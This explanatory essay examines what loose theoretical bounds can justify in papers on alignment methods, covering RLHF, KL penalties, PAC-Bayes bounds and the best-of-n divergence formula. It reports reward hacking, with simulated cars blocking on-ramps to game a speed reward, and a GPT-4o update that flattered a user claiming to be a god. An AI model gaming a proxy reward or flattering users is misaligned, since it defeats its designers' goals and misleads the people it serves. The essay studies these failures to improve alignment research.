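# What loose theoretical bounds can and cannot justify in papers on alignment methods

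## What do theorems do in papers on alignment methods?

An alignment method is a way of training, supervising or checking an AI system so that it does what its designers or users want. Researchers who propose one usually test it on a model, and many also prove something about it. They may prove an upper bound on how often the method fails, or that it would succeed if human preferences had a certain simple form. The proofs are often correct, but trained systems rarely satisfy the assumptions exactly, and a proved bound can be far from the value measured in experiments. Whether that matters depends on what the theorem is for.

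### Training against a learned reward

Much of this theory concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In this setting, a *policy* is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The *reference policy*, or base policy, is the model before the reinforcement learning step.

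The score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that training pushes up in place of the *true reward*, the goal people actually have, which nobody can compute directly. Because the proxy is imperfect, developers usually penalize drift from the reference policy, so the training objective is the average score minus some multiple of the *KL divergence* between the trained and reference policies. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the answers the trained policy gives. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the reference policy flatters the user in one answer in a thousand, the trained policy does so in half of its answers, and nothing else changes, the divergence is about 2.8 (with natural logarithms).

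Most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert, though *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large training runs that omit it. That paper treats the penalty as a last-resort hedge. The penalty limits how far a flawed proxy can move the model but does not correct the flaw.

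*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines *reward hacking* as optimizing the proxy until the true reward falls below that of the reference policy. A policy that disappoints but does no worse than the reference policy does not count. In one of the paper's cases, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, because the two go together under ordinary human driving. Cars trained on speed alone learn to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moves freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely, and the true reward drops from about −2,300 to about −57,000. In language models the symptoms look milder. Lambert's example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the model warmly endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet.

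### Upper, lower, tight, loose

An *upper bound* is a proved statement that a quantity is at most some value, and a *lower bound* is a proved statement that it is at least some value. Researchers want upper bounds on quantities that should be small, such as error, and lower bounds on quantities that should be large, such as reward.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has an example that shows both. A program must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. It sees half as many random draws as there are students, and it may pick any assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers. It will fit the students it has seen perfectly, but it has learned nothing about the others, who make up at least half of the total, and will be wrong about them half the time. Its true error is therefore at least 25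 percent. The textbook's general upper bound for choosing among a finite number of rules gives a little over 83 percent for the same problem. The actual error is about 30 percent, which is above the lower bound because some students are drawn more than once, leaving more than half unseen.

Both bounds are correct. The lower bound is nearly *tight*, meaning that the quantity can come close to it under the stated assumptions. The upper bound is *loose*. It rules out some values but still allows performance worse than flipping a coin. A *vacuous* bound rules out nothing, as when a theorem limits an error rate to 130 percent. Classical bounds for large neural networks are often vacuous.

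Much of the looseness in theoretical bounds comes from their generality. A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every case its assumptions allow, so it must be loose enough to cover unusual cases that will never come up in practice.

Other gaps between theory and practice come from the assumptions themselves. An *idealization* is an assumption that everyone knows to be false of the real system and that theorists make to keep the analysis tractable. RLHF has a standard one, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out: each answer has a hidden score, and the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model. It has consequences that one can check. If people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, and B to C 73 percent of the time, then they must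 prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. Nothing obliges a group of annotators to comply, and Liu and colleagues stress that human feedback is noisy and varies from one annotator to the next. (Philosophers of science have long argued about when a falsehood of this kind does harm.)

*Realizability* is the further assumption that the true function lies in the class the learner can represent. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) explain that, under this assumption, a learner need only find a rule that agrees with all of its examples. Otherwise there may be no such rule, and the learner has to settle for the one with the fewest mistakes. For example, a reward model that computes a weighted sum of an answer's features will never match preferences that depend on those features in some other way, however much data it has. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023)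 argues more generally that learning guarantees are relative to modelling choices.

### One bound, worked through

Suppose that developers have built a classifier to flag harmful answers. They freeze it, run it on 10,000 labelled examples that played no part in training, and find that it errs on 8 percent of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how misleading that figure can be. With probability at least 1 − δ,

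true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of examples. For 95 percent confidence δ is 0.05, and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00015, whose square root is 0.0122. So the true error is at most about 9.2 percent, or 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. The 95 percent refers to the draw of the examples: at most one draw in twenty will mislead by more than this. (A margin that holds in both directions is slightly wider, at 1.36 points.)

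This theorem is unusually useful. The margin does not depend on the classifier's size or how the developers trained it. Using four times as many examples halves the margin. If the developers use the same examples to pick the best of 1,000 candidate classifiers, the margin grows only to about 2.2 points, because the penalty for selection rises with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Hoeffding's inequality can be very loose for rare errors, because it allows for as much variation as quantities between 0 and 1 can have, and rare errors vary much less. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) considers how many samples it takes to show that a system gives ridiculous answers less than 0.052 percent of the time. A test based on a sharper inequality, the Chernoff bound, needs fewer than 10,000 samples. One based on Hoeffding's inequality needs more than five million, even if no ridiculous answers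 turn up. For rare and serious failures, the choice of inequality can determine whether it is practical to collect enough samples for a guarantee.

All of this assumes that the test examples are independent draws from the distribution on which people will use the system. The textbook's example of a violation is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls this assumption the most serious drawback of a standard learning theorem, because it makes the learner like an undergraduate who crams for an exam by solving last year's problems. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond the Black Box* that independent draws also describe training data poorly, since web text comes from mixed sources and varies in quality.

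RLHF by design breaks the assumption that a reward model is tested on the same distribution of answers it will later score. Developers can test the model on 10,000 held-out comparisons and bound its error as above, but they then optimize against it, which changes the answers. Imagine a reward model that always overrates flattery, and a test set in which flattery decides one comparison in a thousand. The flaw adds a tenth of a percentage point to the measured error. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score well, so flattery spreads until half of the answers contain it, and the reward model now misjudges half of what it scores. More test data would not have helped. Ten million comparisons would shrink the margin to 0.04 points, but they would all still come from the old distribution. The theorem remains true for that distribution but no longer applies to the system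 in use. Liu and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy cannot by itself guarantee good results after optimization, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that hacking gets worse as the policy drifts from the data on which the reward model was trained.

### Five jobs

Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, gives three possible reasons to prove a bound: to explain why a learner does well on new data, to predict how well it will do, or to improve the training algorithm. The reason determines what information the bound may use and how to judge the result. The held-out bound is precise, so it is a reasonable tool for prediction, but it is useless as an explanation, since it amounts to saying that the learner does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026)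 likewise distinguishes the prescriptive, descriptive and explanatory value of learning theory.

Papers on alignment methods need a somewhat different list, because they also make claims about safety and about what any method could achieve. In these papers, researchers use theorems to certify a property, predict a measurement, suggest a design, or show that something is possible or impossible. Explanation is not listed separately because, as Nagarajan concedes, explanatory power is arguably subjective, and because a useful explanation should yield testable predictions, which are already on the list.

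To *certify* a system is to establish that it has a particular property, for instance that fewer than one in a thousand of its answers are harmful. Liu and colleagues mention recent work on RLHF that seeks probabilistic guarantees of this kind. Such a guarantee succeeds if someone can check its assumptions for the system as people use it, and if the guaranteed figure is good enough to act on. Any looseness in the bound makes the certificate less useful. A hospital that can tolerate one harmful answer in a thousand gains nothing from a proof that at most four in ten are harmful, even if the real rate is zero.

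A theorem used for *prediction* can be less accurate numerically, but it must meet stricter requirements in every other respect. Nagarajan allows that a "ridiculously large" bound may still rise and fall with the quantity of interest. Such a bound *tracks* the quantity, which can be enough for ranking two methods or choosing a setting. The prediction succeeds if the measurement comes out as the theorem implies in a case where it could easily have come out otherwise. A bound that falls as the training data grow has passed a very weak test, since almost anyone would have guessed that.

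When a theorem serves to *suggest a design*, the judge is the performance of the new method. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the reference policy in true reward. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations, the improvement is at least

(1/r) × ( gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) )

where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward on the behaviour of the reference policy. The symbol χ² stands for the *chi-squared divergence*, the variance of the probability ratio between the two policies, which penalizes large ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the flattery example, where the KL divergence was 2.8, it is about 249. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward would have to rise by nearly seven standard deviations before the theorem promised any improvement at all. Using it as a certificate also requires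 an estimate of r, and therefore some measurements of the true reward.

The same inequality can be useful as a design hint under much weaker conditions. It suggests penalizing the chi-squared divergence, computed over the situations a policy gets into as well as the actions it takes there. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in five environments. In a simulation of insulin dosing, their penalty on situations and actions raised the true reward from about −73,000 to −48,000, while the usual penalty on actions alone did not improve it. For a language model, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, the chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, with a spread of 0.27 between KL runs. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty scored 9.16. The suggested design therefore helped in the insulin task, but in the language model nearly all of the benefit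 came from having any penalty at all.

A *possibility* result shows that something can exist. The universal approximation theorem of 1989 established that neural networks can represent any continuous function, and Gan and colleagues count about 33 years from that theorem to ChatGPT. We cannot infer from representability alone how large a network must be for a given task, or whether training will find the right weights. A possibility result succeeds if there was real doubt that the thing could exist and the assumptions do not remove the reason for that doubt.

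An impossibility result succeeds if it rules out something that people would otherwise try, under conditions they will actually face. Skalse and colleagues found in 2022 that a proxy is "unhackable", in their sense, only if it equals the true reward up to scale. Laidlaw and colleagues took this as a sign that the definition was too strict, and changed it. They also proved that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward, because small changes at each step can lead to very different situations over a long run. Yet in their traffic simulator, a KL penalty of this type raised the true reward from about −2,300 to −1,300. It failed in their insulin simulation, and nobody could have predicted from the theorem alone in which simulation it would work.

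## When is a correct bound vacuous, and what does it fail to explain?

Learning theorists dealt with loose bounds long before alignment researchers did. Large neural networks often perform almost as well on new examples as on their training examples. Theorists traditionally explained this with an upper bound on the *generalization gap*, the difference between a network's true error and its error on the training data. For modern networks, the traditional bounds are vacuous. Tighter bounds exist, but even a fairly tight bound can rank networks badly, and a bound can rank them well without explaining why they succeed.

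### Counting functions

Suppose that a network has a million parameters, each a 32-bit number. Together they contain 32 million bits, so the network can compute at most 2^32,000,000 different functions. That number is finite, and the general bound for choosing among a finite number of rules applies to it. In the form given by Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the following holds for every function in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

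|true error − training error| ≤ √( (ln 2M + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

Here M is the number of functions and N the number of training examples. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each function and adds up the probabilities that training error is misleading. The natural logarithm of 2^32,000,000 is about 22.2 million. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training examples, so we divide by 2N, or 120,000, to get about 185, whose square root is 13.6. The theorem therefore allows training and test error to differ by 1,360 percentage points, although no error rate can exceed 100 percent.

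This calculation is correct. To get the margin below 100 points, the developers would need more than 11 million examples, and 1.1 billion for a margin of 10 points. If they kept their 60,000 examples, a margin of 10 points would limit them to about 1,700 bits, or 54 parameters. Zhao also gives a version for learners that make no mistakes on the training data, whose margin shrinks with N instead of with √N. This is usually a large improvement, but here it gives 370, because the formula no longer has a square root to shrink numbers above 1.

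A more refined way to count uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that a class of functions can label in every possible way. It measures the class's *capacity*, or flexibility, which can differ greatly from the number of parameters. A sine wave whose only parameter is its frequency has infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can match any labels on suitably chosen points. This refinement helps little for neural networks. Zhao notes that the VC bound becomes informative only once there are about as many examples as parameters.

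A vacuous bound does not imply that a model will fail. Finite capacity is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution of data, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that a class without such a guarantee may still do well on the distribution at hand. The theorem therefore implies nothing about how well the million-parameter network will do.

### Networks that fit random labels

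The explanation by capacity could still hold if training reached only a small part of this enormous class, since the network's effective capacity would then be much lower than its parameter count suggests. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one and trained standard image networks on it without changing any settings.

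An Inception network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100 percent training accuracy on both the true labels and the random ones. Its test accuracy was 85.75 percent after training on true labels and 9.78 percent after training on random labels, where guessing would give 10 percent. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2 percent of the random labels, again without any tuning.

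The two CIFAR10 runs have the same architecture, images and optimizer, so a bound that depends only on these has the same value for both. With random labels the gap is about 90 points, so the bound must allow at least that much, and it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels. As Zhang and colleagues explain, this argument applies to bounds based on VC dimension and on *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class can match random labels on the given inputs. It also applies to bounds based on *uniform stability*, which measures how much a learning algorithm's output can change when one example changes, whatever the labels are.

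*Regularization*, the usual name for techniques that discourage complicated solutions, cannot be the main explanation either. Test accuracy was already 85.75 percent without random cropping of the images or a penalty on large weights, and adding both raised it only to 89.05 percent.

Capacity also gives the wrong direction for the effect of model size on test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* reviews 2019 work by Belkin and colleagues in which test error first fell and then rose as models grew, as the textbooks predict. Once the models were large enough to fit the training data perfectly, the error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

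The argument from random labels does not, however, apply to bounds that depend on the labels or on the trained weights. A network might need larger or more finely adjusted weights to memorize noise than to learn a real pattern, and such a bound could reflect the difference.

### A bound that is not vacuous

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, found that the best available bounds based on the size of the weights were still vacuous for networks trained in the ordinary way. They obtained better numbers from a *PAC-Bayes bound*, which applies to a randomized network. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a probability distribution P over the weights. After training, the analyst chooses a second distribution Q around the trained weights, and the network draws fresh weights from Q every time it makes a prediction.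 The bound depends on the KL divergence between the two distributions, the same quantity that limits drift from the reference policy in RLHF:

kl( training error ‖ true error ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) ) / (m − 1)

The small "kl" is the divergence between two coins that land heads with the given probabilities, and m is the number of training examples. In one experiment, a network with 600 hidden units learned from 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The divergence between Q and P was 5,144, which makes the right-hand side about 0.094. The randomized network got 2.8 percent of the training images wrong, so the bound limits its true error to 16.1 percent. The common shortcut of replacing the left-hand side with a simpler square-root formula would have given a limit of about 24 percent.

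A divergence of 5,144 corresponds to about 7,400 bits, whereas a bound based on counting parameters uses all 15 million bits in the network's weights. The divergence can be this small because many settings near the trained weights work almost equally well, so Q can be broad and doesn't have to specify the weights precisely. Dziugaite and Roy found a suitable Q by running gradient descent on the bound, and they centred P on the network's random starting weights.

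| Hidden layers × units | Parameters | Test error, original network | Test error, randomized network | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
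| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 135.2% |

The bounds are five to six times the error of the randomized networks, which make about twice as many mistakes as the originals. Still, the bounds guarantee better-than-chance accuracy for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They also distinguish true labels from random ones, which no bound based on capacity alone can do.

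The bound does less well at ranking the six networks trained on true labels. The three-layer network has the lowest test error but the second-highest bound, while the single-layer network with 600 units has one of the two highest test errors but the lowest bound. This matters little in practice, since the test errors differ by at most half a percentage point, but it shows that a bound can help determine whether a network has learned anything without helping to choose between networks.

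### Bounds that grow with more data

Even if we ignore a bound's size, it should at least fall when the error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several well-known bounds do not. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes, updating the weights after every example, until each network classified 99 percent of its training data correctly by a fixed margin. As the number of training examples m increased, test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, while the bounds rose in proportion to m^0.68. At those rates, using 16 times as much data would cut the error to 30 percent of its former value and make the bounds 6.6 times larger.

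A bound that counts parameters divides a fixed numerator by √m, so it falls as the number of training examples, m, grows. Newer bounds try to improve on this by replacing the parameter count with quantities measured on the trained network, such as how far the weights have moved from their starting values and how much each layer can stretch its input. These quantities are smaller for some networks, but they grow with the amount of training data. In these experiments they grew faster than √m, so the bounds rose. The problem was less severe when the networks were trained with larger batches.

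Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that a better choice of numerator would not fix these bounds. Nearly all of them rely on *uniform convergence*, meaning they show that training error and true error are close for every function in some class at once. Leaving out functions that training never produces makes the class smaller, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in some cases even the smallest possible class gives a nearly vacuous bound.

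Their simplest case is a linear classifier. A few coordinates of each input determine its class, and a very large number of others contain only noise. The learner adds the training inputs from one class and subtracts those from the other, so its weights combine the true direction with the accumulated noise of the training set. Noise in new inputs is almost perpendicular to this accumulated noise, so test error is close to zero. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the accumulated noise pushes each of these examples toward the wrong class, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

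The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for nearly all probable datasets, each paired with every classifier that training can produce. That includes pairs like this one, where the classifier's true error is close to 0 but its error on the dataset is 1. The bound therefore can't be smaller than about 1, even though every classifier in the class has low true error. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units trained to separate points on two concentric spheres.

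Nagarajan's thesis reports only weak evidence for a less radical diagnosis, that the network's outputs are merely exaggerated near its training points. The impossibility result covers only constructed tasks and leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization. In these examples, the result also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds. Deleting the noisy weights can give a good bound, but for a different classifier, and the result rules out extending that bound to the original.

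### Do the measures track the error?

Many papers support a bound by showing that it correlates with test error in a handful of networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test of 40 *complexity measures*, quantities that are supposed to be low when the generalization gap is small. Some come from proved bounds and some from experience. They tried three settings for each of seven choices, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, which gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR10. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. The researchers stopped training each network at the same loss, because otherwise the remaining training loss would have predicted the gap.

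They then compared networks in pairs. For each pair, a measure scores +1 if the network with the higher value also has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The average over all pairs is *Kendall's τ*. Random guessing gives about 0. A measure equal to the true gap plus noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points scored 0.714.

The number of parameters scored −0.175, so larger networks tended to have smaller gaps. A well-known bound that multiplies the stretching factors of the layers scored −0.537, so it ordered about 77 percent of the pairs wrongly. Measures of *sharpness*, or how much the training error rises when one perturbs the weights, did best. One that scales the perturbation to the size of each weight scored 0.484 and ordered about 74 percent of the pairs correctly.

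Two of these measures, both derived from PAC-Bayes theory, are direct evidence that a tighter bound can track the gap less well. One uses random perturbations of the weights and the other uses the worst perturbation, so the worst-case measure should always be larger, and therefore the looser bound. Yet it tracked the gap better, with a score of 0.400 against 0.293.

Jiang and colleagues knew that a high τ could be an artifact of the experiment. They calculated that a measure that reflects a network's depth perfectly, and is otherwise random, would reach a τ of 0.362. To reduce this problem, they also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results. The depth measure's score then falls to 0.11.

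Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. A measure that correctly predicts the effect of nine kinds of change but always gets the tenth wrong can have a good average. It has still failed as a theory, and the average hides where it fails. They therefore judged each measure by its worst result over a family of experimental settings. They tested 24 measures using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, and each measure had some change of settings for which its prediction was wrong 100 percent of the time.

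This is a harsh standard, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat the result as a starting point. When they changed one setting at a time, most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data. None reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth, though some PAC-Bayes measures worked in a large share of cases. The finding about training data seems to conflict with Nagarajan and Kolter's. Batch size may explain part of the difference, since the bounds in Nagarajan and Kolter's study grew with more training data most clearly when the network learned from one example at a time.

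### Tight, tracking, explaining

Defenders of loose bounds usually reply that nobody has optimized the constants, and that bounds are meant to identify qualitative patterns or inspire new algorithms. Dziugaite and colleagues call this the "standard retort". It is a fair reply to the complaint about 1,360 percentage points. But whether a bound has the right qualitative pattern has to be tested by experiment, and many published bounds have done poorly in those tests.

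A held-out bound is tight but explains nothing, and a bound that tracks the error may also leave out its cause. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a *support vector machine*, a linear classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. A quantity proportional to the length of its weight vector bounds its error, and may closely match the measured error across many datasets. Doubling all the weights after training doubles the bound but leaves every prediction unchanged. The vector's length was a by-product of how easily the training procedure could separate the data, so changing it directly has no effect on the error. A researcher could still use the bound to rank classifiers from the same procedure, but shrinking the weights afterwards would not improve them.

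Compression has been the most successful answer to the charge that bounds are vacuous. The counting bound depends on how many bits it takes to pick out one function, and a trained network may need far fewer bits than its parameters occupy. If the million-parameter network compresses to 7,000 bits, in a code fixed before training, the margin with 60,000 examples drops from 1,360 points to about 20. A network that has memorized 60,000 random yes-or-no labels will not usually compress below about 60,000 bits, which gives a margin of 59 points and so guarantees nothing better than guessing. The bound is therefore small only when the network has found some regularity in the data. Zhou and colleagues in 2019 and Lotfi and colleagues in 2022 used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for image classifiers, and Lotfi and colleagues later did so for large language models. The guarantees apply to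 the compressed network, which may perform somewhat worse than the original.

By 2026 the argument had moved from whether such bounds exist to what they explain. On one popular account, which Wilson and others defended in 2025, large networks generalize because they can represent almost anything but prefer simple functions, meaning those with short descriptions, among the ones that fit the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, from August 2026, argues that this account lacks a theorem comparable to the classical one. Classical theory gives a guarantee for simple *classes* of functions, whether or not the world is simple. The same guarantee applies to a small class made up entirely of complicated functions. The newer account instead relies on the simplicity of *individual* functions, which depends on the language used to describe them, and no comparable theorem connects that kind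 of simplicity to good predictions. Compression bounds come closest, but they are tight only if functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code. To support that condition, Lotfi and colleagues appeal to the structure of real datasets, which is an assumption about the world.

The objection is sound about explanation, but it does not weaken the bound. Once someone has compressed a particular network, they can measure its compressed length, and the guarantee then holds without assuming that the world is simple, though it still needs independent examples. The bound does not explain why training finds compressible networks. Dziugaite and Roy left a similar question open in 2017, which was whether ordinary training must lead to regions where many nearby networks work equally well.

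### Alignment as a generalization problem

These difficulties now matter for alignment theory. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing the single proxy reward with a large collection of specific requirements, each with its own measure of loss, distribution of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to resemble human drivers on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare emergencies. Once the car meets a requirement's threshold, further improvement on it earns no credit, so smoother routine driving cannot make up for a failure to brake. The designers train the system on a sample of requirements, and alignment becomes a question of whether it also satisfies requirements it has not seen.

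Most of the theorems are about checking a finished system. They are held-out bounds with two levels of sampling, first of requirements and then of situations within each one, and they need no assumptions about the system's size or training. The paper contains no experiments and does not evaluate any bound numerically, but several of its theorems have explicit constants, so one can calculate what they require.

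One procedure certifies that the system badly violates few requirements. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the designers want 95 percent confidence that the system's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 1 percent of requirements. They draw 600 requirements, test each on 35 situations, and accept the system only if it passes all 600. This takes 21,000 tests, which is easily feasible.

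Good systems may fail certification. If the permitted failure rate is 5 percent and the system's true rate is 1 percent on every requirement, two failures in 35 tests are enough to miss the threshold, and the system will do so by chance on about 29 of the 600 requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that their certificate limits only false acceptances. Testing each requirement on more situations would help but cost more.

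Their other checking procedures estimate how much worse the system does on the whole population of requirements than on those used in training, measured by squared excess over the thresholds. A system that exceeds every threshold by 0.1 has an average squared excess of 0.01, so an accuracy of 0.01 is not an excessive demand. The simple estimator needs 350,563 new requirements and about 70 million tests to reach that accuracy. A more elaborate estimator has the best possible dependence on accuracy, up to constant factors, but with the allocation in its proof it needs about 440 million tests. It needs fewer tests than the simple estimator only at accuracies finer than about 0.0015.

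A further theorem, about training, assumes that some system satisfies almost every requirement by a margin, and that the designers can always train a nearly optimal model for any weighting of the training requirements. They repeatedly train a model and then give more weight to the requirements it handles badly. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time someone uses it, and with high probability its average loss is below the threshold on every training requirement. For 1,000 requirements and a guaranteed improvement of 0.1 per round, the theorem requires about 31,700 rounds, each of which produces a separate model. Fewer rounds may well be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

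None of these results shows that success on the training requirements carries over to unseen ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this the main open question and acknowledge that existing complexity measures are often too loose to explain even ordinary generalization. They mention that for a finite class of systems, with the exact loss known on every training requirement, an elementary counting argument bounds the difference between the proportions of requirements violated in training and in the wider population. For the million-parameter network and 1,000 training requirements, that bound is about 105, although the difference cannot exceed 1.

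## Can alignment methods be compared by their bounds?

Upper bounds alone cannot show which of two alignment methods fails less often, because the bounds may be loose by different amounts. Suppose theorists prove that method A fails on at most 20 percent of prompts and method B on at most 30 percent. B would still be better if its true failure rate were 5 percent and A's were 15 percent. Ranking A above B requires an upper bound on A's failure rate that is below a lower bound on B's. Some papers on alignment methods compare only upper bounds, and others plot an upper bound as if it were a measurement.

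### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling*, one of the simplest alignment methods, requires no further training of the language model. It draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n gives higher scores but also more drift from the reference policy. Researchers often compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning by plotting reward against KL divergence from the reference policy, and prefer the method that gets more reward for the same divergence.

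To place best-of-n on such a plot, several papers since 2020 have used a formula (with natural logarithms, as everywhere below):

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

Each possible answer has a percentile u, the share of the reference policy's probability that falls on answers with lower reward. The best of n draws from the reference policy falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by the derivative of uⁿ, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the answers that best-of-n returns, which is log n − (n − 1)/n.

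The formula treats percentiles as continuous, as if no single answer had a noticeable probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If one answer covers a range of percentiles, the formula counts movement within that range as drift, even though the answer stays the same.

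In their first example, the reference policy gives a good answer and a bad answer equally often. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the good answer, whose divergence from the reference policy is log 2, or 0.693. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6, more than five times the true value. Another example has five answers, and the reference policy gives the best one once in 10,000 draws and the other four equally often.

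| n | Formula | True value, two answers | True value, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 1.82 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.69 | 5.67 |

With five possible answers, the true divergence levels off near 1.4 while best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best answer, then rises again once n is large enough to find the best one. The formula rises steadily throughout. It still ranks different values of n correctly, but comparing best-of-n with another method depends on the actual size of the divergence.

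In the two-answer example, reinforcement learning with a suitable KL penalty produces exactly the same policy as best-of-100. A researcher who estimates the divergence from samples for reinforcement learning, but takes it from the formula for best-of-100, will plot the same policy at both 0.69 and 3.6. Best-of-n will then seem to need much more divergence to reach the same reward.

Because the formula never underestimates best-of-n's divergence, any error makes best-of-n look worse than it is. Gao et al. (2023) and Mudgal et al. (2024) used the formula and still found best-of-n competitive with reinforcement learning, or better, at equal divergence. Correcting the error can only strengthen that finding. If another paper used the formula and found that best-of-n lost, that result may not hold after the correction.

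How much this matters depends on the prompts. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. At n = 100, this guarantees an error below 0.01 if every answer's probability is below about one in two million. Long answers usually meet this condition because they can be worded in so many ways, but short factual answers often don't. Beirami and colleagues chose the prompt "What is the capital of France?" by hand to show the effect, and with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model the formula was already loose at about 20 draws. The bound on the error can itself be very loose. With two equally likely answers and n = 100, it allows an error of 9,900, while the true error is 2.9.

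Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses the reference policy's probability of the selected answer. It follows the true divergence closely in their examples. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still use the old formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, where they call it the conventional measure of optimization pressure and apply it with up to 8,192 draws. At that n, the same guarantee requires every answer to have a probability of at most one in 13 billion. Their main result does not depend on the divergence, because it concerns the highest reward at any n.

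Theorists can rank methods without this difficulty when exact values are available. *Rewind-and-repeat* draws answers until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a draw reaches it with probability w, the divergence is exactly log(1/w), and the method beats a fresh draw from the reference policy with probability 1 − w/2. When every individual answer is improbable, best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), and the formula gives its divergence. To win 95 percent of the time, best-of-n takes 19 draws and has a divergence of 2.00, while rewind-and-repeat takes ten draws on average and has a divergence of 2.30. The better method therefore depends on whether it matters more to stay close to the reference policy or to limit the number of draws.

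### One reward model for many users

Best-of-n and RLHF both depend on a reward model, which developers usually fit with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that a user gets utility u(x), between 0 and 1, from answer x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the user prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

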